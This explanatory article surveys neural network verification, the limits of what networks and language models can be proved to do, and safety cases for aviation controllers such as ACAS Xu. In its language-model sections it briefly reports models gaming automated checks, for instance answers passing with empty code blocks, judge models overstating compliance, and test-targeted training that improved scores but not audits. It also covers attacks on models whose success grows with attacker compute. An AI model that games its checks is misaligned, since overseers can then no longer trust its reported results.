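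Soltanalian starts from formulas with m clauses in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them always fail. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. The network built from a formula has a largest output of m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold halfway between is about 0.017m from both. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight and bias moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The noise therefore almost never changes the answer, and verifying the noisy network still tells the two kinds of formula apart. Soltanalian notes that this result concerns the worst starting networks and does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

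### Networks that run again and again

Bournez and colleagues also study the simplest closed loop, in which a network's output becomes its next input. For any computer program, they construct a width-4 network that carries out the program when run in this loop.

The network stores the program's memory as a number in base 4, writing 1 for each 0 bit and 3 for each 1 bit. The number is at most 1/2 if its first digit is 1 and at least 5/6 if its first digit is 3. This gap lets a continuous function read the digit. Ordinary binary would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes. When the network reads an invalid digit, its fourth value rises above 0 and stays there, so the specification can ignore these inputs.

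Determining whether the system ever reaches a forbidden state is then as hard as predicting what a program will do. The difficulty depends on the time limit.

| Time limit | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T steps, with T written as T tally marks | NP-complete | Someone can check a violation by running all T steps |
| T steps, with T written as an ordinary number | NEXP-complete | No method takes only polynomial time |
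| None | Undecidable | No algorithm always gives the right answer |

The first two rows differ because a long time limit can be short when written as an ordinary number. A limit of a million steps takes only seven digits.

Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that the closed-loop problem is undecidable even for a trivial plant (the system under control) that takes the controller's output as its next state. The controller has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It simulates a machine with two counters, using two of its values for the counters and the third for the current line of the program. Simplifying the plant therefore does not always make verification possible.

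Both undecidability proofs need numbers of unlimited length. A controller that stores three 32-bit numbers has at most 2⁹⁶ states, so a verifier could in principle follow every run until it repeats, although this could take far too long. Undecidability also means only that no single method works for every system, so a proof for one particular controller may still be easy.

### Unstable neurons in practice

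*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 verifiers on common hardware. Each tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN came first again, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. All three use branch-and-bound.

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the larger ones are not always harder to verify. For a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each, verifying a property originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The network with 138 million parameters classifies images, and some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change.

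In one of the competition's benchmarks, a program called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. Given a network and a specification, it rewrites the network so that some of its stable neurons become unstable. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron outputs z. The expression 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) gives the same value but uses two unstable neurons. The rewritten network satisfies the specification if and only if the original does, but the verifier may have to consider more cases.

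A developer can also train a network to have fewer unstable neurons by adding a penalty for each neuron whose range contains zero. Pruning can help too, because removing connections narrows the ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 0.6x₁ plus ten more inputs with a weight of 0.05 each, and every input lies between −1 and 1. Its weighted sum ranges from −0.1 to 2.1, so it is unstable. Without the ten small connections, the range is 0.4 to 1.6, and the neuron is stable. The pruned network computes a different function, so a proof for it does not cover the original.

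Stability limits what a network can do, because a network whose neurons are all stable over some region is linear there. But it doesn't have to reduce overall capacity much. For example, the folding network uses all 16 of its neurons, but only two are unstable near any one crossing.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested what makes verifiers run out of time. They built 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction and gave each of five leading verifiers ten minutes per problem.

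In one family of networks, the first part of each network maps the whole input set to a single point, so the rest of the network, whatever its size, always receives the same values. Four of the five verifiers proved all five networks robust, in less than six seconds on average. The other verifier could not process this type of network.

Another family uses pairs of unstable neurons that are never both off. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, the larger of max(0, x + 0.1) and max(0, 0.1 − x) is always at least 0.1, but a method that bounds each neuron separately gets a lower bound of 0. The choice of verifier can matter as much as the network. Of 14 such networks, the verifier PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou proved 2.

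The share of unstable neurons did not predict timeouts by itself. It had little effect on them when the output was sensitive to only a few inputs, which fits Ferlez and Shoukry's result that having few inputs can make verification easier.

Troxell and colleagues also found that several verifiers reported robust networks as unsafe, mostly because of rounding when the permitted disturbance was very close to the largest safe one. In a separate test, a bug made one popular verifier report unsafe networks as safe. The developers have since fixed the bug.

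### Does extra width make certified networks harder to check?

Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. The earlier width experiments showed that interval analysis can prove robustness for a larger share of training images when such networks are wider. The results are less clear for complete verification. For a new competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained seven-layer image classifiers in a normal and a wider version, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

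| Images and largest change per colour value | Width | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first pair, the wider network seems less robust, but the time limit could explain the whole difference. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's true score would be 74.6% and the normal one's 72.6%. The results therefore show that the wider network is harder to check, but not which network is more robust.

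Width made no difference to the timeouts at 8/255. Training against larger disturbances may keep the bounds tight at either width, though the comparison does not test this. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time without giving an answer.

### Certificates that take one run of the network

Some network designs avoid the search. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on networks with a known limit on their Lipschitz constant. Such a classifier's output scores for a single input are enough to calculate a safe radius around that input.

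Suppose the Lipschitz constant is at most L, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. If the input moves by r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r, so the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·L·r. If the highest score leads the next by m, no disturbance smaller than

m / (√2·L)

can change the predicted class. The calculation takes one run of the network, so its cost grows only as fast as the cost of using the network. It doesn't matter how many neurons are unstable.

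A large lead is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is small. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary 56-layer network with one whose L is at most 1, on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's highest score led by 10.2, but a disturbance of about 0.07 removed the lead. The restricted network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

Anil and colleagues proved that a plain ReLU network cannot compute |x| if L is limited in the usual way, by restricting each layer. A shortcut connection solves the problem. For a single input, one design that Brau and colleagues describe reduces to x − 2·max(0, x), which equals −|x|. Adding 1 gives the brake controller with its full margin, and its safe radius is exact. At x = 0.3 the output is 0.7, and the brake's decision changes at x = 1, which is 0.7 metres away. More generally, the review cites a proof by Murari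 and colleagues that restricted ReLU networks with shortcuts can approximate every function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The guarantee also has to be large enough to be useful, so training rewards the network for choosing the correct answer by a wide margin. More training data also helps, according to Brau and colleagues, who report that Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points with artificial images (*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, 2024) and that another study found a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set. A more recent design, LipNeXt, extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters. But standard attention layers, which transformers depend on, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and no transformer yet has guarantees comparable to those of image networks without attention.

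A certificate that is quick to compute can be wrong. A common way to estimate L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the safe radius too large. The review describes one program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct. Methods that approach L from above avoid this error.

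The certificate can also be too cautious. If the network's output changes more slowly than L allows, the true safe distance is larger than the certified radius, so a small radius is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

### From one decision to unlimited time

Lipschitz certificates and the competition's verifiers cover one output at a time, but a specification such as "never hit the obstacle" covers an unlimited number of decisions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer address this with VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a control envelope already proved safe. The envelope specifies a set of permitted actions for each state rather than a single action. Its proof relies on an invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave as long as it takes only permitted actions.

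Take the car that approaches a stationary obstacle with brakes that slow it by at most 5 m/s². The viability kernel, d ≥ v²/10, can serve as the invariant. Suppose the controller chooses an acceleration a every 0.1 seconds. While the car is moving, the envelope permits a if

d − 0.1v − 0.005a ≥ (v + 0.1a)²/10

The left side is the distance after 0.1 seconds, and the right side is the stopping distance at the new speed. Full braking always passes this test. At 10 m/s and 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the car has to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more.

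The verifier only has to show that the network's output satisfies this inequality at every state in the invariant. If it does, the car ends every step in the invariant, so it never hits the obstacle, however long the journey. The closed-loop claim is now a specification for the network alone, so the verifier does not have to simulate the car. This is consistent with the undecidability results, because someone has to supply the envelope and the invariant, and no algorithm can find them for every system.

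The inequality contains squares, which most verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace the curved limits with straight ones that are at least as strict. They pass the result to a standard verifier and check any violation it finds against the exact formula.

Verification times differed among eight networks of the same size, each with 270 ReLU neurons, that advise pilots on avoiding a collision. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, proving two of the networks safe for unlimited time (leaving aside the "clear of conflict" advice) took less than half an hour each. The other six were unsafe, and finding every region of unsafe states took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, a pilot was already following advice to climb when the network advised descending instead, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

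The theoretical upper limit on the method's running time doubles with each added neuron, so 270 neurons raise it by a factor of about 10⁸¹. The actual times were far shorter, but 270 is still the largest number of neurons that Teuber and colleagues have verified. Verifiers that check robustness around a single input sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they cover only a tiny part of the input space. A proof of safety for unlimited time has to cover every state in the invariant, where many more neurons can switch on or off.

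## Do these limits carry over to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The largest have more than a trillion parameters, so limits from having too few neurons rarely matter for them. Obstructions that arise because a controller's output is continuous also mostly disappear, because text consists of separate tokens and a continuous function can take any values at separate points.

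Other limits apply at every size. Suppose a model must tell locksmiths how to open a certain lock but refuse to tell burglars. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same message, the model receives the same input, and extra parameters won't help it tell them apart. A transformer's fixed depth also appears to limit the length of the log it can track in one pass, unless it writes out intermediate steps.

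### Forbidding a string

At each step, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program that runs the model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

Since eᶻ is positive for every z, every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string has a positive probability too. No language model of any size can satisfy the specification "never produce this string" under plain sampling.

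Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 10, 8 and −4, and the specification forbids the third. Its probability is e⁻⁴/(e¹⁰ + e⁸ + e⁻⁴), or about 7 in 10 million. A system that chooses ten million tokens a day this way would produce the forbidden one about seven times a day. If training lowers its score to −18, the probability falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹³, or about one occurrence in 450 years. Training can therefore satisfy a limit of 10⁻¹² on the probability but not a limit of 0.

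A mask satisfies even the strict version. Before sampling, the program replaces the forbidden token's score with minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly 0. The other two tokens then have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. To block a longer string, the program masks a token only when it would complete the string. It has to compare characters rather than tokens, because several sequences of tokens can spell the same text. Like HardNet's final layer, the mask corrects the output and works regardless of the model's weights.

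Always choosing the token with the highest score also removes the obstacle, as long as that token is never the forbidden one. Rounding can remove it too, because in 32-bit arithmetic a token's probability becomes 0 once its score is about 104 below the highest.

Asking a model to avoid a word is less reliable than masking it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of rule and found that they obeyed a ban on a given word about 90% of the time. But a mask only blocks particular strings, and a rule like "Never reveal the patient's diagnosis" forbids more sentences, in every language, than anyone could list.

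### Can a network store the rules?

Yao claims that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, because they include many independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and cultural taboos, that can't be compressed much. This kind of argument can work, because a network with N parameters of b bits each can compute at most 2^(N·b) functions, so it cannot compute a function whose shortest description is much longer than N·b bits. But Yao does not estimate how many bits the rules require or how many a network can store.

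Other researchers have measured how much information a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers.

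United States federal law gives an idea of how long the rules might be. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) counts 21.4 million tokens, which here are roughly words, in the federal statutes of 2019. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) reports that federal regulations recently shrank by 611,419 words, or 0.57%, which implies a total of about 107 million words. The statutes and regulations together come to about 129 million words.

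Sixteen bits are enough to identify any word in a list of 65,536 without any help from context. At 16 bits per word, which is a generous estimate, the law takes up about 2.1 billion bits. The table shows how many parameters a network would need to store that much.

| What the network learned from | Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 0.6 billion |
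| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 1 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 2 billion |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 3 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times, mixed with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 41 billion |

The last row shows the worst case that Allen-Zhu and Li describe, and they found that marking the useful text with a special token recovers most of the lost capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters, such as the largest Llama 3.1, would need only about a quarter of one percent of its capacity to store federal law.

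A model could run out of storage under harsher assumptions. If 200 countries each had as much law as the United States, a network would need about 206 billion parameters to store every word at 2 bits per parameter, and twice as many at 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

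However, obeying a law does not require reciting it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, 20.5 billion words in total, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. At the same density, federal law would fit into about 44 million parameters. A model can also look up a statute when it needs one, so its weights don't have to hold the text. Yao's claim therefore fails for a body of rules the size of federal law. It remains unsupported for safety rules in general, because nobody has measured how much information they contain.

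Applying rules is a different problem from storing them. "Drive slowly near a school" takes few bits to store, but to follow it a driver has to recognise a school. Vasileva's models had every rule in their input and still broke many. On a rule about using unique words, their answers averaged 78.6% for partial compliance but fully obeyed the rule only 28.4% of the time.

### Following many instructions at once

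Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report that included every word from a list of 10 to 500, exactly as written. They ran each test five times with different lists, and a program checked which words appeared. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of required words they included.

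| Model | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| o3, medium reasoning effort | 98.4 | 91.8 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

A score of 98.4% on 100 words means the report left out 1.6 of them on average, so it would usually fail a specification that required all 100.

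Newer models do far better at this task. In May 2026, Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first got results similar to the original ones on three of the older models. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. On the longest lists, some models failed in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes said that the request was impractical.

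GPT-5.5 did much worse on Vasileva's test, which combines up to 12 kinds of rule, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden letter and sentences in order of length. An answer passes only if it obeys every rule. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, but its pass rate fell below 50% at seven rules. The pass rates of 12 models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer.

Part of the difference is in the scoring. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still leaves out about 50, which would count as a failure on Vasileva's test. The kind of rule matters too, because a model only has to include a word once, but it has to keep track of sentence lengths throughout the answer. The number of rules a model can follow is therefore a poor measure of its capacity.

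Small error rates add up quickly when every rule must hold. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. To obey 100 independent rules with 99% probability, a model has to obey each one 99.99% of the time. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words in a meaningless text and found that the model could handle about 37 replacement rules at 95% accuracy. If its errors were independent, an answer that used each of the 37 rules once would be error-free only about 15% of the time.

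Kutomanov calls this number the model's instruction capacity, but it describes one set of trained weights, not everything the architecture can compute. Several results suggest that the architecture was not what limited the models in these experiments:

- With the same 500 words, o3 did better at high reasoning effort than at medium effort.
- Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second on Vasileva's test when it could write 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096.
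- Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters passed 12.4% of Vasileva's tests, and the version with 70 billion passed 11.6%.
- In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models followed formatting instructions 2 to 21% less often when they also had another task to do. A more prominent reminder brought compliance back to between 90 and 100%, although it became unreliable when several instructions applied at once.

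Changing the reasoning effort, output length and prompts did not change the models' parameter counts. If a model follows an instruction after a reminder, its weights could already produce the right answer. But longer reasoning gives a transformer more steps of computation, so too little computation may explain some of the original failures.

Some sets of instructions are also hard or impossible to satisfy because they conflict, and a larger network can't remove a contradiction. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing tension between instructions is an important reason performance falls as more are added.

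### Does a larger language model resist attack better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models are harder to manipulate with inputs designed to make them fail. The largest models had about a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Among models that had not been trained against such inputs, larger ones were not consistently more robust.

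Size helped more with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total, and their defences often carried over better to kinds of attack not seen in training. Attackers could still raise their success rate steadily by using more computing power. When developers doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs, although the developers' disadvantage shrank as models grew.

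Similarly, larger image classifiers became more robust only if their training rewarded robustness enough. In both cases, the smaller models may have robust weights that training did not find, and the tests covered only particular attacks.

### Is training or capacity to blame?

If retraining the same architecture fixes a failure, the architecture was not the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic retrained older Claude models on different kinds of data. A model trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost never misbehaved in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. These models had the capacity to behave better than they did after their earlier training.

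Better training can outweigh a large difference in size. Kutomanov notes that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Kutomanov also describes a more recent experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting every requirement raised its score by 6.7 percentage points.

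There is also evidence that size matters. In a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with 500 required words, GPT-4.1 scored 48.9%, its mini version 27.2% and its nano version 16.2%. This fits a capacity limit, but the smaller models may also have been trained differently, and the test does not separate the effects of size and training. Newer models' perfect scores on the same list show that the older results were not a limit for language models in general, but it is still unknown whether an architecture as small as the nano version could do as well.

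Guo argues that the architecture alone sets a ceiling on reasoning accuracy, citing as evidence that extra training on reasoning examples of the best length recovered less than four percentage points. But the failure of retraining does not establish the cause, just as it did not for the networks that could not learn the Game of Life.

On balance, the evidence suggests that changes in training, prompting or run-time computation can fix many of the failures researchers have measured. It doesn't show that any language model could satisfy a strict safety specification. A model that behaves well in every test may still fail on some other input. Kutasov and colleagues saw a version of this problem when training on cases that resembled their test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

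### Specifications in ordinary language

To determine whether an architecture can satisfy a specification, we need to know which outputs the specification allows for each input. "Do not help anyone cause harm" doesn't settle, for instance, whether a model may explain how a common poison works to a worried parent, a novelist or a stranger who gives no reason. Without knowing the allowed outputs, we can't calculate a margin or count the bits that a safe function needs, and a verifier has nothing to check. A failure in testing may also reflect the tester's reading of the rule rather than the model's limits.

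Researchers study rules that a program can check, such as whether a word appears in a report, as substitutes for the rules people care about. The results hold for the substitutes, and extending them to the original rules takes a further argument. Vasileva notes that this approach leaves out requirements such as factual accuracy and consistent tone. In her experiments, models also exploited gaps in the checks. When a rule required blocks of code, 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty ones.

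Another common substitute is a second language model that judges the first one's answers, but it can greatly overestimate how often they meet the requirements. Kutomanov reports that Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once and measured how often the models followed all ten. The share was 65.7% according to a judge model, but 21.3% according to a program that checked the same requirements.

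People may also disagree about what the rule permits. Yao points out that if a system must avoid everything that any stakeholder considers unsafe, the combined prohibitions could cover every behaviour. No network of any size could then satisfy the specification. If the stakeholders agree to prohibit less, the specification may become satisfiable without any change to the model.

Parts of a vague rule can still be made precise. For example, a developer can require that a model never send money without a person's approval, and have the payment system enforce this regardless of what text the model produces. This requirement can be satisfied with a model of any size, but it does not cover the advice the model gives to the person who approves the payment.

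## Should a safety case justify the choice of capacity?

A developer who wants to put a neural network into a car or an aircraft usually has to persuade a regulator that the network is safe. The standard document for this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control. A safety case for a collision-avoidance network might include the claim that the network is large enough to follow its rules. For the most capable language models, a developer may instead argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

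### How a safety case works

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used notation for drawing this argument as a diagram, with boxes for the claims, the strategies that connect them, the evidence, and the context and assumptions under which the argument holds.

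For the brake controller 1 − |x|, the top claim might be that the brake meets its specification wherever the cart is on the track. Three smaller claims would support it:

- The network's output has the right sign, with a margin of 0.5, at every position where the specification fixes the answer. The evidence is a verifier's proof.
- The position sensor is always wrong by less than half a metre. The evidence is a set of calibration measurements.
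- The program on the cart computes the same function that the verifier checked. The evidence is a comparison of the two, including their rounding.

These claims are enough because the output changes by at most 1 per metre, so a sensor error of less than half a metre changes it by less than 0.5, which the margin covers. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.6 metres, the argument fails, although the proof about the network is still correct. None of the three claims is about the size of the network.

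### What current guidance asks for

Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building safety cases for machine learning components. At the training stage, the developer claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate for meeting the safety requirements. The evidence for this claim is a development log that records each decision and the reason for it.

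This comes close to asking for a capacity claim, but a developer can meet it with weak evidence. In the paper's worked example, the developer of a road-sign detector picks a well-known type of network because others have used it for driving, and plans to start from weights trained for an autonomous truck. That record makes it plausible that the architecture is large enough, but it doesn't show that any setting of the weights would meet the requirements for this detector.

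The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific guidance in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 to help developers before binding rules exist. EASA asks developers to consider the trade-off between bias and variance when they choose a family of models. A family with too little capacity has high bias, so even its best member fits the data poorly. A family with too much capacity for the available data has high variance, so a different training sample would produce a noticeably different model. Developers also have to assess the effects of pruning and of reducing the precision of the weights.

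These questions about capacity mostly concern average error. The crop-spraying drone could have low bias and low variance and still spray a thin strip outside its zone.

The concept paper also calls for generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. EASA and the Zurich start-up Daedalean explored these bounds in two reports on design assurance for neural networks. The latest version of the second report is *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024).

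Binding rules are coming. In late 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA also plans a third issue of the concept paper, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

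The aviation industry is writing its own standard, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 its publishers, SAE International and EUROCAE, aimed to release it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The road vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, has separate sections on choosing AI technologies and architectures and on assurance arguments.

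AMLAS and the EASA concept paper both ask the developer to give reasons for the choice of architecture, but not to prove that the chosen architecture contains a safe model.

### Why a separate capacity claim may add nothing

If a complete verifier proves that a trained network meets its whole specification, then the network's architecture is large enough to meet it. The safety case doesn't need to argue this separately, and doing so wouldn't reassure anyone who doubts the proof.

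Requiring a safety case to justify the choice of capacity could do harm. Four neurons are enough to keep the point inside the square, but the theorem of Ferlez and Shoukry gives a network of 722 pieces. A regulator who insisted on a general size bound would push the developer to replace a tiny network that is easy to verify with a large one that is not. Reviewers would also spend time on a claim whose failure would not show that the system is dangerous.

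We think this argument is correct whenever such a proof exists, but most developers don't have one. Paterson and colleagues say that formal verification does not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. They add that robustness, the property researchers most often prove, can lose its connection to what matters for safety.

### When the evidence is a test

Most safety cases for neural networks therefore rest on tests. Capacity appears in some of the statistical bounds, as supporters of capacity claims point out, but not in all of them.

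Suppose a developer wants to show, with 99.9% confidence, that a finished network fails on at most 1% of inputs. A network that fails more often would pass n random tests with probability below 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 0.001 at n = 688, so 688 tests without a failure are enough. The calculation does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

The argument from testing works only if the developer fixed the network before seeing the test data. If the developer tries 100 networks on the same data and keeps one that passes, each needs 1,146 tests, because any of the 100 might have passed by luck. Training is an extreme case, since it selects from all the functions the architecture can compute. A network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^425,760 functions. To rule out luck for all of them, the developer needs about 29 million training examples without an error. With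 8-bit weights, about 7 million are enough.

Capacity therefore matters when a network is assessed on its training data. AMLAS avoids this by requiring verifiers to use data the developers have not seen. A claim about capacity is most useful where fresh data is scarce, as it is for near collisions between aircraft.

Testing on fresh data has limits too. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A developer relying on tests alone would need almost 7 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 790,000 years, to support that rate at the same 99.9% confidence.

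### When the network will change

A proof that a network satisfies a safety specification covers one set of weights. When developers retrain the network on new data, prune it to save memory or store its weights with fewer digits, they produce a different function, which needs its own proof. A capacity claim can't replace that proof, but it can show which changes would leave the network unable to satisfy the specification.

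If a developer prunes the brake controller from two neurons to one, no retraining can make it safe. Stating in the safety case that the task needs at least two neurons per layer would prevent the attempt.

The specification can also change. Suppose a network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons safely handles a track with 128 crossings, and the railway then adds another crossing of the same kind. The output now has to change sign 258 times, which requires at least 257 neurons, so no amount of retraining will make a 256-neuron network satisfy the new specification. If the original safety case had stated how the required size depends on the number of crossings, the operator would have known that the network was too small as soon as the railway announced the new crossing.

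Size also affects whether a proof is computationally feasible, although the number of unstable neurons usually matters more. The developer has to choose the architecture before there is a trained network to verify. Under AMLAS, developers build the safety case alongside the system, so early versions of the case cannot contain a proof. At that stage, the best evidence available is the developer's reasons for expecting the architecture to be large enough and a verifier to be able to handle it. Once the proof exists, the developer can move those reasons to the development log.

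### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated a score for each piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a table. In an early prototype, the table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on many aircraft.

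Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network reads five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 13,305 parameters in total. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 megabytes. Using many small networks also makes each decision faster, because the aircraft runs only one at a time.

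Memory and speed determined the size of these networks, which leaves open whether they are large enough to be safe. If each score in the table takes four bytes, the table covers about 100 million situations. Recording only the best of five pieces of advice for each situation takes about 230 million bits, but the 45 networks hold about 19 million, so they can't reproduce every possible table of that size. They may still be large enough to be safe, because neighbouring situations in the real table usually call for the same advice, and safety doesn't require an exact copy.

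In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the networks. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another network was supposed to report "clear of conflict" or continue advising a weak left turn when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left". The verifier found an input for which the network did neither.

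Those properties concern single decisions. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the advice is followed instantly and the other aircraft flies straight. Even so, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

These failures rule out a safety case for the current networks, regardless of any argument about capacity. They don't show that 300 neurons are too few, because retraining networks of the same size might fix the failures, and the original table might lead to some of the same collisions. An engineer could check the table by running the failed encounters with it in place of the networks. If the table avoids the collisions, the compression introduced the fault, but either the size of the networks or their training could be responsible.

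### A model argument

The top claim of a safety case for a system like this would need to be roughly that the aircraft stay at least a stated distance apart in every encounter the case covers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The stated distance and the list of encounters are the right ones | Hazard analysis and records of real air traffic |
| Some policy keeps the aircraft apart in every listed encounter | A calculation of the viability kernel for a model of both aircraft |
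| The architecture can represent such a policy | None, if a proof covers the next claim. Otherwise, a safe network with the same layout or a bound on the size that is enough |
| These networks keep the aircraft apart | A proof for the closed loop, or tests on fresh data with a stated failure rate |
| The computer on the aircraft runs the same networks | A check of rounding, timing and compiled code |
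| The system stays safe after updates | A rule that every new set of weights needs new evidence, with a minimum width and precision for compressed versions |

A developer with only test results can't treat the capacity claim in the third row as settled, because passing a million tests doesn't prove that the networks, or any others with the same layout, meet the specification everywhere.

If the proof fails in some situations, the developer could keep the part of the table that covers them and use the networks everywhere else. The claim about representation then concerns the networks and the partial table together. This uses some memory, but the developer may reach a safe system sooner than by searching for better weights.

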